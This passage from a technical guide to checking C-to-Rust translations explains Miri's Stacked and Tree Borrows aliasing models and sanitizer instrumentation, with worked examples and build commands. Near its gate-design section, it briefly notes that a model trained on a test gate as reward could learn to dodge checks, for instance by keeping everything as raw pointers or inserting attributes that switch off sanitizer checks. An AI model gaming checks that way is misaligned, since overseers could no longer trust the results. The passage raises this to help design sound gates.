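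The slice version of `add_into` from the first section shows the difference in timing. In the call `add_into(a, a, n)`, both slices cover the same array. Under Stacked Borrows, creating the shared slice disables the mutable one, so passing the mutable slice to `add_slices` is already UB. Under Tree Borrows, the program enters `add_slices`, but the reads through `src` leave `dst` conflicted, so the first write to `dst[0]` is UB. A one-element array is enough to trigger either report.

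### Two pointers into one buffer

C code often moves two pointers through the same array. This made-up routine replaces each element by the sum of all the elements up to it:

```c
void running_sum(int *a, size_t n) {
    int *prev = a, *cur = a + 1;
    for (size_t i = 1; i < n; i++)
        *cur++ += *prev++;
}
```

A translator that turns every non-const pointer into a mutable reference might produce this:

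```rust
pub unsafe fn running_sum(a: *mut i32, n: usize) {
    let prev = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(a, n) };
    let cur = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(a, n) };
    for i in 1..n {
        cur[i] += prev[i - 1];
    }
}
```

Suppose a test calls it with three elements. The table shows the run under both models, omitting references that exist only inside library functions. Under Stacked Borrows, all elements have the same stack until the first report. For Tree Borrows, the table gives the states at `a[1]`.

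| Step | Stacked Borrows: items, bottom to top | Tree Borrows: states at `a[1]` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | `a` SharedReadWrite | neither slice exists |
| Create `prev` | `a` SharedReadWrite, `prev` Unique | `prev` Reserved |
| Create `cur` | `a` SharedReadWrite, `cur` Unique | `prev` Reserved, `cur` Reserved |
| `i = 1`: read `prev[0]` | **UB**: no item for `prev` | no change |
| `i = 1`: read `cur[1]` | | no change |
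| `i = 1`: write `cur[1]` | | `prev` Disabled, `cur` Unique |
| `i = 2`: read `prev[1]` | | **UB**: `prev` is Disabled |

Stacked Borrows rejects the program because two mutable references cover the same memory and the program uses the older one. Tree Borrows rejects it only when the program reads an element through `prev` after changing it through `cur`. If the test array has two elements, the loop runs once and Tree Borrows accepts the run, while Stacked Borrows still rejects it. A gate that uses Tree Borrows therefore depends more on its test inputs.

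This translation probably computes the right sums today when compiled natively. The Rust compiler marks references as non-overlapping for LLVM only when they are function arguments, and `prev` and `cur` are local variables. The sums could become wrong if a later edit moved the loop body into a function that took `prev` and `cur` as arguments. An easy fix here is to use one slice and two indices, since `a[i] += a[i - 1]` needs no second reference.

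### Where the models disagree

Ralf Jung, who works on both models, compares them in the blog post *From Stacks to Trees*. One of his examples copies an element of an array `a` to the next position:

```rust
let from = a.as_ptr();
let to = a.as_mut_ptr().add(1);
std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(from, to, 1);
```

Only Stacked Borrows rejects this. The method `as_mut_ptr` takes a mutable reference to the whole array, and creating that reference counts as a write, which removes the item for `from`. Under Tree Borrows the new reference is Reserved, and `from` stays valid because `as_mut_ptr` doesn't write anything.

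Now suppose the program writes through `to` before it creates `from`:

```rust
let to = a.as_mut_ptr().add(1);
to.write(0);
let from = a.as_ptr();
std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(from, to, 1);
```

Only Tree Borrows rejects this version. The write changes the node of `to` from Reserved to Unique. Then `as_ptr` takes a shared reference to the whole array, which counts as a foreign read, and the node becomes Frozen. The copy then tries to write through `to`, which is UB. Stacked Borrows accepts the program because its lenient rule for reads disables the mutable reference but not the raw pointer `to`. For Tree Borrows, Jung advises setting up all the raw pointers before the first write through any of them. A translator can do this mechanically in many functions, since C programmers tend to declare their pointers at the top.

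The models also differ on which memory a pointer may access. Under Stacked Borrows, a reference and the raw pointers derived from it may access only the memory that the reference's type covers. If a translation casts `&mut v[0]` to a raw pointer and uses it to access `v[1]`, the program has UB, because the stack of `v[1]` has no item for that pointer. Tree Borrows accepts this as long as the reference's parent could access `v[1]`. C programmers routinely use a pointer to the first element to access the whole array, and Villani and colleagues list several bug reports from people surprised by the stricter rule. When a translation imitates inheritance, casting a `&mut Shape` to a `*mut Circle` and reading the radius is also UB under Stacked Borrows, even if the shape is part of a circle.

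If a program casts a mutable reference to `*const T`, Stacked Borrows also makes the resulting raw pointer read-only, even if a later cast turns it into `*mut T`. C functions like `strchr`, which takes a `const char *` and returns a `char *`, lead to such casts. Tree Borrows ignores the difference between `*const T` and `*mut T`.

The narrow range is useful for testing translations. In the struct from the previous section, an 8-byte name is followed by a flag. If the program gets its pointer from `name.as_mut_ptr()` and writes a ninth byte, Miri reports the overrun into the flag when using Stacked Borrows. With Tree Borrows, it normally accepts the write because the write stays within the allocation. Switching to Tree Borrows to avoid errors about harmless code therefore also loses reports of some real buffer overruns.

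### The tests of 30,000 libraries

Villani and colleagues measured how often the difference matters by running the tests of the 30,000 most downloaded libraries on crates.io, Rust's public package registry. They first ran each test separately in Miri with both aliasing models off, to remove tests that could not provide any information about aliasing. They then ran the remaining tests once with each model and raised the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds.

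The researchers left out ten libraries that took more than a week. The others had 674,748 tests, of which 460,182 (68%) passed the filtering run. Another 16% used something that Miri doesn't support, such as a call to a C function, and 11% ran out of time. About 4% failed for ordinary reasons, and 1.5% had UB unrelated to aliasing.

Of the tests that passed, 6,568 had an aliasing error under Stacked Borrows and 3,023 under Tree Borrows, which is 54% fewer. Most of the Tree Borrows errors were in tests that Stacked Borrows also rejected:

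| | Passed under Stacked Borrows | Aliasing error under Stacked Borrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed under Tree Borrows | 452,790 | 3,564 |
| Aliasing error under Tree Borrows | 31 | 2,992 |

The remaining 805 tests had some other outcome in at least one of the two runs, mostly a timeout. Tree Borrows timed out on 451 tests and Stacked Borrows on 63. Villani and colleagues doubt that many of the extra timeouts hide errors, because aliasing errors usually appear in the first few iterations of a loop.

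The 31 tests that only Tree Borrows rejected came from 12 libraries. Four relied on the lenient rule for reads, usually because the code created an unnecessary reference. Their maintainers accepted small fixes. The largest fix, for a library with 12 failing tests, changed about 30 lines.

If anything, the comparison understates the advantage of Tree Borrows, because some library authors had already used Miri for years and changed their code to satisfy Stacked Borrows. But the error rates, 1.4% of the filtered tests under Stacked Borrows and 0.7% under Tree Borrows, are a poor guide to translated code. Most of these libraries contain only safe code, and programmers wrote them in Rust from the start. A translation that builds slices from C pointers creates references in the way that leads to aliasing errors. The filtering run also removed every test that called C, but a partly translated program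 calls C constantly.

### What the proofs cover

An aliasing model helps a compiler only if it rules out enough programs to justify optimizations. *Stacked Borrows* (Jung, Dang and colleagues, 2020) proves that its model lets a compiler move memory accesses across calls to unknown code while looking at only one function. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof, verified this result.

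Villani and colleagues did the same for Tree Borrows in about 32,000 lines of proof. Their strongest results concern references passed as function arguments, because protectors guarantee that these stay valid during the call. A compiler may insert, delete and reorder reads and writes through such a reference, even with unknown code in between. The unknown code must not receive the mutable reference, the first write must stay where it is, and any new writes must come after it. For references without protectors, they proved less, but they did show that a compiler may swap two adjacent reads. Stacked Borrows doesn't allow this swap, even though ordinary compilers do it without any aliasing model.

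In exchange, Tree Borrows does not let the compiler insert a write before the first write in the original function. Jung had been pleased that Stacked Borrows allowed this optimization, but it requires mutable references to be unique from the moment they are created, which makes the copying example with `from` and `to` illegal.

The proofs don't show that Miri with Tree Borrows catches everything the real compiler exploits. The compiler passes its aliasing assumptions to LLVM through the `noalias` attribute, which LLVM's manual describes only informally, so nobody can yet prove that Tree Borrows matches `noalias`. The proof framework also doesn't treat data races as UB. Testing in Miri supports the claim that safe Rust never breaks the Tree Borrows rules, but no one has proved it. Work on the proofs also revealed mistakes in the model. Villani's web introduction *Tree Borrows* (2023) lists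 corrections from October 2023 and July 2024, which added the conflicted mark and changed what happens when a function returns.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

When the paper appeared in 2025, Jung wrote in *The Tree Borrows paper is finally published* that the model had changed little since the earlier blog posts. Miri's version has since changed in three ways that affect translated code.

In the paper's version, a single `Cell` anywhere in a type made the whole shared reference permissive. Unsafe code could use a reference to a pair of an `i32` and a `Cell<i32>` to change both fields without triggering a report. Miri now tracks interior mutability byte by byte by default, so the plain integer is Frozen and only the bytes inside the `Cell` have the Cell state. If a translator has wrapped one field of a struct in a `Cell` to permit shared changes, Miri still checks the other fields. The option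 `-Zmiri-tree-borrows-no-precise-interior-mut` restores the old behavior.

The second change adds support for wildcard pointers, which come from integer casts. The tree code records which references the program has exposed, and Miri reports an access through a wildcard pointer if none of those references could permit it. Under Stacked Borrows, Miri discards most of its information about the stack at a location after an access through a wildcard pointer, so it can miss later errors there. This is a reason to use Tree Borrows for C programs that store flags in pointers.

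The third change is optional. With `-Zmiri-tree-borrows-implicit-writes`, every mutable reference passed to a function counts as written at the start of the call. According to Rust's code, such a reference starts as Unique, and an attribute can exempt individual functions. Implicit writes would justify many of the inserted writes that Tree Borrows otherwise forbids, but would also make more programs invalid. C programmers often leave out `const` on parameters that a function only reads, and a translator may turn these into `&mut`. By default, Tree Borrows treats a call to such a function as a read, so an existing shared reference to the same memory stays valid. With implicit writes, the call disables the shared reference, and the next use of it is UB.

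### Choosing a model for a gate

Jung and colleagues write in Miri's documentation that Tree Borrows catches "all aliasing violations that current versions of the compiler might exploit". They expect Rust's final rules to be stricter, so a program that passes under Tree Borrows may later count as having undefined behavior. They consider this much less likely for a program that passes under Stacked Borrows.

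A gate that runs plain `cargo miri test` uses Stacked Borrows, perhaps without anyone intending it, and will reject some translations that every current compiler handles correctly. In the library tests, more than half of the Stacked Borrows errors disappeared under Tree Borrows. Discarding a large translation because it takes a pointer to `v[0]` and uses it to read `v[1]` is wasteful if the pipeline spent hours producing it, but little is lost if the pipeline can generate ten versions of a small function and keep one that passes under both models.

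Accepting code that only Stacked Borrows rejects postpones the problem, since the program works with today's compilers and its owners can rerun the tests when Rust settles its aliasing rules. This is reasonable for code with maintainers and a working test suite. It is riskier for a translation that nobody will maintain after delivery, because someone may rebuild it years later with a compiler that relies on stricter rules.

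Most gates should reject code that fails under Tree Borrows and flag code that fails only under Stacked Borrows for a closer look. Some of the errors found only under Stacked Borrows are overruns from one field into the next, which are bugs under any rules. Others come from pointer setup that a small edit can fix. Running only Stacked Borrows on the assumption that it is stricter would be a mistake, as the 31 library tests show. Running both takes longer, and Tree Borrows is more likely to hit a time limit.

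A script can use the notes in Miri's reports to separate aliasing errors from errors such as a use after free, which do not depend on the choice of aliasing model. For example, a test file in the Rust project that records Miri's output contains an aliasing error with the note that "the Stacked Borrows rules it violated are still experimental". Because the models are still changing, a stored result is only meaningful together with the Miri version and options that produced it.

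If the gate's result is used as a reward in training, the choice of aliasing rules also affects the code a model learns to write. Penalizing every Stacked Borrows error could teach the model to set up its pointers carefully, but it could also teach the model to keep everything as raw pointers, which have fewer aliasing rules to break.

### References in place of raw pointers

This suggests an argument against the usual goal of translating into idiomatic Rust. Replacing raw pointers with references makes a translation safer to use, but it also adds aliasing obligations that no standard sanitizer checks.

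The first half holds for callers in safe Rust, because the borrow checker stops them from passing overlapping slices to `add_slices`, and they can't pass a null or dangling reference either. It doesn't hold where unsafe code turns a C pointer into a reference, because the translated code then relies on guarantees that may never have held in the C program. In C, a programmer uses the `restrict` keyword to promise that a pointer doesn't overlap with others, and Villani and colleagues find that its rules closely resemble those for Rust references. Turning every `int *` parameter into `&mut i32` is therefore a bit like adding `restrict` to all of those parameters in the C program without checking the callers.

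AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer have nothing to report in `running_sum`, because every access is to live, initialized memory and there is only one thread. They do not track which reference an access came through. At most, a sanitizer could detect a bad access caused by an optimization that wrongly assumed the code followed the aliasing rules. Of the tools in common use, only Miri checks the aliasing rules themselves, though the research tool BorrowSanitizer is meant to check them in native programs.

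But the two kinds of pointer differ less than that argument implies. Raw pointers in translated code must still follow the rules if the program derived them from a reference, as the copying example shows. C also has an aliasing rule that Rust lacks. With some exceptions, a C program must not write memory as one type and read it as another, and large programs such as the Linux kernel are compiled without the optimizations that rely on this rule. A Rust translation that uses raw pointers throughout is not subject to that rule and has few new aliasing rules to follow.

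When both the caller and the function are safe Rust, the borrow checker has already enforced the aliasing rules. The risk is concentrated where unsafe code creates a reference from a raw pointer, and a half-finished translation has the most places like this. A pipeline that converts one function at a time creates one at almost every call between old and new code, and removes it only when it converts the caller. Miri tests are therefore most valuable in the middle of such a conversion, when the decline in unsafe code already looks like progress.

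When C code needs overlapping access, safe Rust can often express it. One slice with two indices is enough for `running_sum`. For `add_into`, both parameters could be shared slices of `Cell<i32>`, which may overlap and still permit writes. The call `add_into(a, a, n)` then doubles the array, as it does in C, without undefined behavior under either model.

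## AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer builds of Rust code

Miri attaches a provenance to every pointer. In a native program a pointer is only an address, so the sanitizers keep records about memory instead. AddressSanitizer (ASan) records which bytes the program may currently access, and MemorySanitizer (MSan) records which bits are initialized. Both store these records in shadow memory, a region that the program itself doesn't use. The compiler adds instructions that read and update the shadow memory, and links in a run-time library that intercepts calls to functions such as `malloc` and `free`.

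### Shadow memory and redzones

ASan has one shadow byte for every aligned group of eight program bytes. On 64-bit x86 Linux, this formula gives its location:

```text
shadow address = (address >> 3) + 0x7fff8000
```

Shifting right by three bits divides the address by eight, and the constant moves the result into the region that ASan has reserved. The legend in Rust's *sanitizer* documentation gives the meaning of each value. These are the main ones:

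| Shadow byte (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 00 | the program may access all eight bytes |
| 01 to 07 | it may access only the first 1 to 7 bytes |
| fa | redzone beside a heap block |
| fd | freed heap memory |
| f1, f2, f3 | redzones around stack variables |
| f8 | stack variable whose scope has ended |
| f9 | redzone beside a global variable |

A redzone is a strip of memory that no correct program touches. ASan poisons redzones, which means it marks them as forbidden. Its `malloc` leaves a redzone beside each heap block, and the compiler adds others around stack variables and globals. On Linux, `Box` and `Vec` get their memory from `malloc` by default, so Rust's heap data has redzones too.

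Before a read or write of up to eight bytes, the compiler inserts a check that amounts to this:

```text
s = shadow byte for the address, as a signed number
if s != 0 and (address & 7) + size > s:
    report an error
```

The expression `address & 7` gives the position of the access within its eight-byte group. Markers such as `fa` are negative when read as signed bytes, so any access to a poisoned group fails the check.

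### A heap overflow with addresses

Suppose a test calls the raw-pointer version of `add_into` with a source array of three `i32` values but sets `n` to 4. The array takes up 12 bytes on the heap. If ASan's `malloc` places it at address `0x602000000010`, the memory around it looks like this:

| Program addresses | Contents | Shadow address | Shadow value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `0x602000000000` to `0x60200000000f` | redzone | `0x0c047fff8000` and next | fa fa |
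| `0x602000000010` to `0x602000000017` | elements 0 and 1 | `0x0c047fff8002` | 00 |
| `0x602000000018` to `0x60200000001f` | element 2, then 4 unused bytes | `0x0c047fff8003` | 04 |
| `0x602000000020` to `0x60200000002f` | redzone | `0x0c047fff8004` and next | fa fa |

The loop reads element 2 at `0x602000000018`. Its shadow byte is 04, and the access starts at position 0 of the group, so 0 + 4 is not greater than 4 and the read passes. The next iteration reads four bytes at `0x60200000001c`, which has the same shadow byte. This access starts at position 4, and 4 + 4 is greater than 4, so ASan reports a heap buffer overflow with the source line of the read and the place where the program allocated the array.

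Rust's documentation has a similar stack example, in which a program reads a fifth element from an array of four. The formula maps the bad address, `0x7ffe400e6250`, to `0x100048014c4a`, where the report shows the marker `f3`.

### Freed memory

When the program frees a heap block, ASan marks it with `fd` and puts it in quarantine, a queue of blocks that `malloc` may not reuse yet. ASan reports any access to the block while it is there. This would catch the `alloca` bug from the first section, in which a loop wrote to a vector that Rust had already freed. ASan also reports double frees, another bug from that section.

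ASan poisons a stack variable when its scope ends. A second example in Rust's documentation saves a pointer to a variable `x` in a global, leaves the block that contains `x`, and writes through the pointer. The shadow byte for `x` is `f8` by then, and ASan reports the write. According to the documentation, setting `ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_stack_use_after_return=1` lets ASan catch uses of a variable after its function has returned.

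ASan also reports memory leaks by default on Linux. As with Miri, this can fail a translation that has no UB.

According to Rust's documentation, ASan should give no false reports. However, ASan's own error output includes a warning that a report may be false if the program uses `vfork`, `swapcontext` or its own method of unwinding the stack. Some C programs switch between tasks with `swapcontext`, so a stack error reported in a translation of one of these programs may be false and is worth checking.

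### What AddressSanitizer misses

ASan's check depends only on whether the address is accessible, however the program arrived at it. Most of its misses follow from this.

In the example above, the next heap block could start at `0x602000000030`, which is the address of `src[8]`, 32 bytes from the start of the array. If that block is in use, its shadow byte is 00 and ASan doesn't report the read. Redzones are larger beside larger blocks, but by default they never exceed 2,048 bytes. A translation that stores a table as one long array and multiplies the row number by the wrong width can easily overshoot the array by more than that. Miri rejects the read because the pointer belongs to a different allocation from the block being read.

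HWAddressSanitizer, a variant for 64-bit ARM processors, is better at detecting these jumps. It stores a small tag in the unused top bits of each pointer and a matching tag for every 16 bytes of memory. In an example from Rust's documentation, a pointer with tag `2c` reads just past a vector into memory with tag `00`, and the mismatch triggers a report. A jump into another live block normally causes a mismatch as well, though two blocks can have the same tag by chance. According to the documentation, this variant also needs much less memory.

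ASan also misses overflows inside a heap block, such as the earlier one from an 8-byte name field into the flag after it. Putting a redzone between the two fields would change the struct's layout and break code that shares the struct with C.

The same problem affects programs whose own allocator divides one large block among many objects. C programmers can call ASan's library to poison the unused parts of such a block. If the translation drops those calls, ASan will detect fewer errors in the Rust program than in the C original.

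Memory can also leave quarantine while the program still has an old pointer to it. The quarantine holds 256 megabytes by default on Linux, and once it is full, the oldest blocks become available to `malloc` again. If `malloc` reuses one of them, its shadow bytes return to 00, and a read through the old pointer passes the check but returns the new allocation's data. This might happen in a test that replays hours of traffic through a translated server, but not in a unit test that allocates a few kilobytes.

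ASan does not check alignment, and it can miss a misaligned access that runs out of bounds because it normally checks only one shadow byte per access. Suppose a parser casts a pointer to position 6 of an 8-byte buffer to `*const u32` and reads four bytes. The first two bytes are in the buffer and the last two are in the redzone, but ASan accepts the read because the shadow byte for position 6 is 00.

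*LITERSAN* (Xia, Huang et al., 2025) cites an evaluation in which ASan failed to detect around half of the memory errors in a set of C and C++ programs. The evaluators wrote those programs for the test, so the figure does not mean that ASan misses half of the errors in ordinary code. It does show that a run without an ASan report is weak evidence against the kinds of errors in those programs.

### How MemorySanitizer tracks uninitialized data

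MSan has one shadow bit for every bit of program memory. A shadow bit of 1 means that the memory bit is uninitialized. When the program allocates memory, MSan sets its shadow bits to 1. When the program writes a value, instructions that the compiler added also write the value's shadow, which is all zeros for a constant. Copying data also copies its shadow, so the same bits are marked as uninitialized in the copy.

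Arithmetic needs a second calculation on the shadow bits. For an exclusive or, a result bit is uninitialized if either input bit is. For a bitwise and, MSan can be more precise, since a 0 on one side makes the result 0 regardless of the other side. If `a` and `b` have shadows `A` and `B`, the shadow of `a & b` is:

```text
(A & B) | (a & B) | (A & b)
```

For addition, MSan approximates the result with `A | B`. This ignores carries, so MSan can treat a high bit as initialized even though an uninitialized low bit affected it.

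MSan reports an error when an uninitialized value could change what the program does. The usual cases are a branch that depends on the value, a memory access that uses it as an address, and a system call that passes it to the operating system. MSan can also check a value when the program passes it to a function, if the compiler has marked the argument as always initialized.

MSan reports an error only when a program uses uninitialized memory, not when it copies it. Programs often copy structs with unused padding or buffers that are only partly filled, and Rust explicitly allows this with `MaybeUninit`, so reporting every copy would produce far too many errors.

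Rust's documentation demonstrates the delay with a program that creates an array of four uninitialized numbers, declares it initialized with `assume_init`, and prints the third number. The report points to `fmt_u64`, a standard library function that turns numbers into text. That location would be little help to a person or model trying to repair the program. With the option `-Zsanitizer-memory-track-origins`, the report also shows where the uninitialized value came from, in this example by naming the variable and the line that copied it.

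Miri stops earlier, at `assume_init`, and it does so even if the program never prints the number. The two tools can also disagree about whether there is an error at all. Here is a made-up fragment of translated C that sets a flag in a byte it never cleared:

```rust
let p = libc::malloc(1) as *mut u8;
*p |= 1;                        // set the lowest bit
if *p & 1 != 0 { start(); }     // test the lowest bit
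```

In a build without optimizations, MSan tracks the byte like this, with a question mark for an unknown bit:

| Step | Value | Shadow bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| allocate the byte | ???????? | 11111111 |
| set the lowest bit | ???????1 | 11111110 |
| select the lowest bit | 00000001 | 00000000 |

The condition of the `if` is fully initialized, so MSan reports nothing. This is correct at the processor level, because the branch goes the same way whatever the other seven bits are. In Rust the fragment is still UB because the second line reads an uninitialized byte as an integer, and Miri stops there. Setting the byte to zero first fixes the problem. A test gate that runs only MSan would accept the fragment, even though future compilers might not preserve the behavior the programmer intended.

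Miri and MSan also give different results for padding. As described earlier, Miri can report a byte-by-byte comparison of a copied struct even if the program zeroed the original. MSan usually doesn't, because native code tends to copy the whole block, including the padding, and MSan also copies the shadow zeros that mark those bytes as initialized.

### What is lost before LLVM IR

The sanitizers add their checks after the compiler has discarded some of the information that Rust's rules depend on. If a translation uses `transmute` to turn the number 2 into a `bool`, both sanitizers report no error because the resulting byte is accessible and initialized. The compiler passes some facts about valid values to LLVM as optimizer hints, but neither sanitizer checks whether they are true.

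LLVM IR also drops most information about pointer types, so it doesn't distinguish a `*mut i32` from a `&mut i32`. Xia and colleagues needed this distinction for their sanitizer, so they modified the Rust compiler to label instructions that involve raw pointers or come from unsafe code.

Provenance does not exist at run time, so ASan cannot check it. In the earlier example that computed the address of `x` from a pointer to `y`, the write goes to a live variable, so ASan reports no error, even in a build where the assertion then fails.

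In a January 2026 update on Rust's project goals, BorrowSanitizer's developers proposed new compiler instructions, called retags, to preserve more information for checking the aliasing rules. Retags let a tool detect when the program creates or passes on a reference. At that time, the research prototype still lacked error reporting and support for atomic memory accesses. The developers planned to compare its results with Miri's once it could test real libraries.

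The compiler also runs each sanitizer's pass after the optimization passes, as Rust's *Sanitizers support* explains, so optimizations can remove UB before the sanitizer adds a check for it. In the stack overflow example above, the program never uses the fifth element after reading it. ASan reports the read in a build without optimizations, but the optimizer may delete the read in an optimized build.

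### Debug and release builds

Cargo, Rust's build tool, makes a debug build unless someone passes `--release`. A debug build leaves most of the program's memory accesses in place, so the sanitizers can check more of them. It also turns on checks in the standard library, which since Rust 1.78 include checks of the conditions that many unsafe functions require. The call `add_into(NULL, NULL, 0)` in the slice version therefore stops a debug build at `from_raw_parts_mut`, although ASan has nothing to report because the program never accesses any memory.

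A debug build also panics on integer overflow. This can stop a translation that was meant to keep C's unsigned wraparound but uses an ordinary `+`. The panic is a real difference from the C program, but it keeps the sanitizer from checking the rest of the test. Setting `overflow-checks = false` in the build profile lets the run continue.

Release builds run faster, and they can also expose errors that debug builds miss. If code breaks an aliasing rule that the optimizer relies on and the optimizer produces a wrong index, only the optimized build will make the bad access that ASan can detect. A gate with time for only one build should still use debug, because ASan can't detect a bad access that the optimizer has deleted. A release run is a useful addition when the translation will ship as a release build.

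### Building a Rust program with a sanitizer

The traditional method needs a nightly compiler. This command builds and runs a project's tests with ASan on Linux:

```text
RUSTFLAGS=-Zsanitizer=address \
  cargo +nightly test -Zbuild-std --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnu
```

For the other two sanitizers, `memory` or `thread` replaces `address`. The compiler doesn't allow any two of the three in one program, so a gate that uses all three has to build the translation three times. The `--target` option is necessary even when building for the same machine. Without it, Cargo also applies the sanitizer to build scripts and to procedural macros, which run inside the compiler. Tests in documentation comments need the same setting in `RUSTDOCFLAGS`.

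Rust's documentation lists these systems:

| Sanitizer | x86-64 | 64-bit ARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AddressSanitizer | Linux, macOS, FreeBSD, Fuchsia | Linux, macOS, Fuchsia |
| MemorySanitizer | Linux, FreeBSD | Linux |
| ThreadSanitizer | Linux, macOS, FreeBSD | Linux, macOS |

Translations of Windows programs therefore have to run their portable parts on another system to use any of the three.

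The compiler decides for each function whether to add checks. For example, the attribute `#[sanitize(address = "off")]` excludes a function from ASan. The attribute is useful for rare low-level code, but a generated translation could also include it, so a gate should search for it.

### Why the standard library matters

The option `-Zbuild-std` rebuilds Rust's standard library with the sanitizer's checks. The copy that normally comes with the compiler lacks these checks, and how much that matters depends on the sanitizer.

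ASan can miss errors in precompiled library code. The run-time library still poisons redzones and freed blocks, and the translated code still checks its own accesses. But if the translation passes a dangling pointer to a precompiled library function, that function reads the freed memory without checking the shadow byte. Generic functions such as most methods of `Vec` are less affected, because the compiler usually compiles them as part of the program that uses them.

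With MSan, the same omission produces false reports. Suppose a precompiled library function writes text to a buffer without clearing the buffer's shadow bits. MSan still treats the buffer as uninitialized, so it reports an error when a correct translated program branches on the first character. Similarly, ThreadSanitizer can report a nonexistent data race if it misses an operation inside the library that synchronizes threads.

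*Prebuilt sanitizer instrumented rust-std*, a design document for the Rust compiler, uses this difference to argue for ready-made versions of the library. Rebuilding the library is an unstable feature and, according to the document, was unlikely to become stable soon. MSan and ThreadSanitizer would therefore have required a nightly compiler even if the sanitizer options became stable. The document proposes storing several versions of the library side by side, with the compiler choosing the right one.

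### Stabilization by late 2026

Rust's developers eventually chose a different arrangement, in which each sanitizer has its own compilation target. Rust's *x86_64-unknown-linux-gnuasan* describes a copy of the normal Linux target with ASan always on and a standard library that already contains its checks. Users download it with `rustup`, Rust's installer, and need neither of the `-Z` options:

```text
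rustup target add x86_64-unknown-linux-gnuasan
cargo test --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnuasan
```

Rust's *x86_64-unknown-linux-gnumsan* and *x86_64-unknown-linux-gnutsan* describe the equivalent targets for MSan and ThreadSanitizer. All three targets are for 64-bit x86 Linux only. The developers plan to remove them once rebuilding the standard library becomes stable, and a gate that depends on these names will then need an update.

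According to the Rust Blog (2026), the developers had merged the ASan target by February 16, 2026 and the other two by March 31. Jakob Koschel, who works on the targets, said his next step was to stabilize MSan and ThreadSanitizer. Rust's plan for this work, *Stabilize MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer Support*, described ASan and the separate leak checker as "close to being stabilized". The main changes listed in the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (November 12, 2026) don't involve sanitizers, and Rust's manual still lists the general `-Zsanitizer` option as unstable.

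For a pipeline on x86 Linux, the new targets prevent the most common setup mistake, which is running MSan with an ordinary standard library and then rejecting good translations because of false reports. The translation's C dependencies still need their own MSan build, because uninstrumented C code can cause false reports too.

### Checking only the risky pointers

ASan checks every memory access that remains after optimization, including many that the Rust compiler has already proved safe. Xia and colleagues built LiteRSan to avoid this redundant work. It uses neither shadow memory nor redzones.

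LiteRSan first analyzes the program at compile time. It finds the raw pointers that unsafe code uses directly, then follows each one backwards and forwards to find other pointers that may refer to the same memory. In one of the paper's examples, a program moves a string from the variable `token` to `local_token`, saves a raw pointer to the string, and lets `local_token` go out of scope. The raw pointer now dangles, and the program later builds a new `Box` from it. LiteRSan checks the raw pointer and the `Box` but not `token`, because Rust forbids any use of that variable after the move. Two earlier tools that reduce ASan's checks, ERASan and RustSan, rely on an analysis designed for C and C++ that doesn't account for moves, so they also check `token`.

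For each pointer that could go out of bounds, LiteRSan records the capacity of the memory block, the number of initialized elements, and the pointer's position. This lets it catch a jump into a neighboring block, which ASan misses if the jump passes over the redzone. The count of initialized elements matters because a `Vec` often reserves more memory than it uses, and ASan treats the reserved space as accessible. For pointers that could outlive their memory, LiteRSan records which pointers belong together and which one owns the memory. It has special rules for nine standard library functions that can defeat Rust's bounds checks, such as `Vec::set_len`, which changes a vector's length without checking it.

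Xia and colleagues measured the additional cost on 28 widely used Rust benchmarks:

| Tool | Extra running time | Extra memory | Extra compile time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteRSan | 18.84% | 0.81% | 97.21% |
| ERASan | 152.05% | 739.27% | 1,635.35% |
| RustSan | 183.50% | 861.98% | 1,193.31% |

This comparison doesn't include ASan itself. Xia and colleagues put its typical slowdown at two to three times, but they also write that ERASan and RustSan cut its overhead by 71.4% and 62.3%. If those reductions held for the 28 benchmarks, plain ASan would make them about six times slower. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the program, so it is worth timing ASan on a pipeline's own translations before deciding how much time to allow for it.

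Compile time also matters because a gate typically builds each translation once and runs a few short tests. A tool that makes compilation 17 times slower, as ERASan does here, could easily add more time than it saves. LiteRSan roughly doubles compile time.

Xia and colleagues argue that their analysis finds every risky pointer by design, but concede that compiler optimizations and dynamically linked code can make it miss some in practice. LiteRSan does not check for data races, errors inside C libraries or misuse of `transmute`, and it would not catch the invalid `bool` either.

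LiteRSan's overhead is low only when most of the program is safe Rust. In C2Rust output, nearly every pointer is a raw pointer that unsafe code uses directly, so LiteRSan would have to check nearly all of them and would probably lose much of its advantage over ASan. It should help more with translations from language models, which tend to confine raw pointers to a few functions. If a pipeline gradually replaces raw pointers with safe code, LiteRSan's overhead would fall, while ASan would keep checking accesses that the compiler has already proved safe.

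## Data races: ThreadSanitizer and Miri's schedule exploration

AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer do not report an error when two threads use the same live, initialized variable without synchronizing. ThreadSanitizer (TSan) and Miri both look for such data races with vector clocks. Checking the aliasing rules does not replace this check because, as Jung and colleagues point out, those rules deliberately leave raw pointers unrestricted. C2Rust-style output consists largely of raw pointers and mutable global variables.

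### The happens-before order

Two accesses form a data race if all of these are true:

- They are in different threads and touch the same memory.
- At least one is a write.
- At least one is not atomic.
- Neither happens before the other.

One operation happens before another if it comes earlier in the same thread or if a chain of synchronization connects them. Starting a thread, waiting for it to finish, and unlocking a mutex that another thread then locks all create such connections. So does an atomic store with "release" ordering, once another thread reads the stored value with "acquire" ordering. Two accesses a second apart still race if no synchronization connects them.

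Data races can enter translated Rust through global variables. C2Rust turns a mutable C global into a `static mut`, which any thread can access in unsafe code. Here is a made-up example:

```rust
static mut total: libc::c_int = 0;

pub unsafe extern "C" fn add(n: libc::c_int) {
    pthread_mutex_lock(&raw mut lock);
    total += n;
    pthread_mutex_unlock(&raw mut lock);
}
```

Thread A calls `add(5)` and then prints `total` without taking the lock. Thread B calls `add(7)`. The unlocked read is a data race in C as well as in Rust, and the translation preserves it. Many C programmers would consider the read harmless because it only fetches one integer. Marking the variable `volatile` in C, or using `read_volatile` in Rust, doesn't remove the race, because volatile accesses are not atomic.

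### Vector clocks, step by step

Each thread has its own vector clock, which holds one number for every thread. The thread's own entry is its current time, and each other entry is the latest time in that other thread that happens before this thread's next operation. With two threads, A and B, the clock (2, 1) means time 2 in A and time 1 in B.

For each memory location, the detector stores the thread and time of the last write, plus a clock of the reads since then. Jung and colleagues describe two checks:

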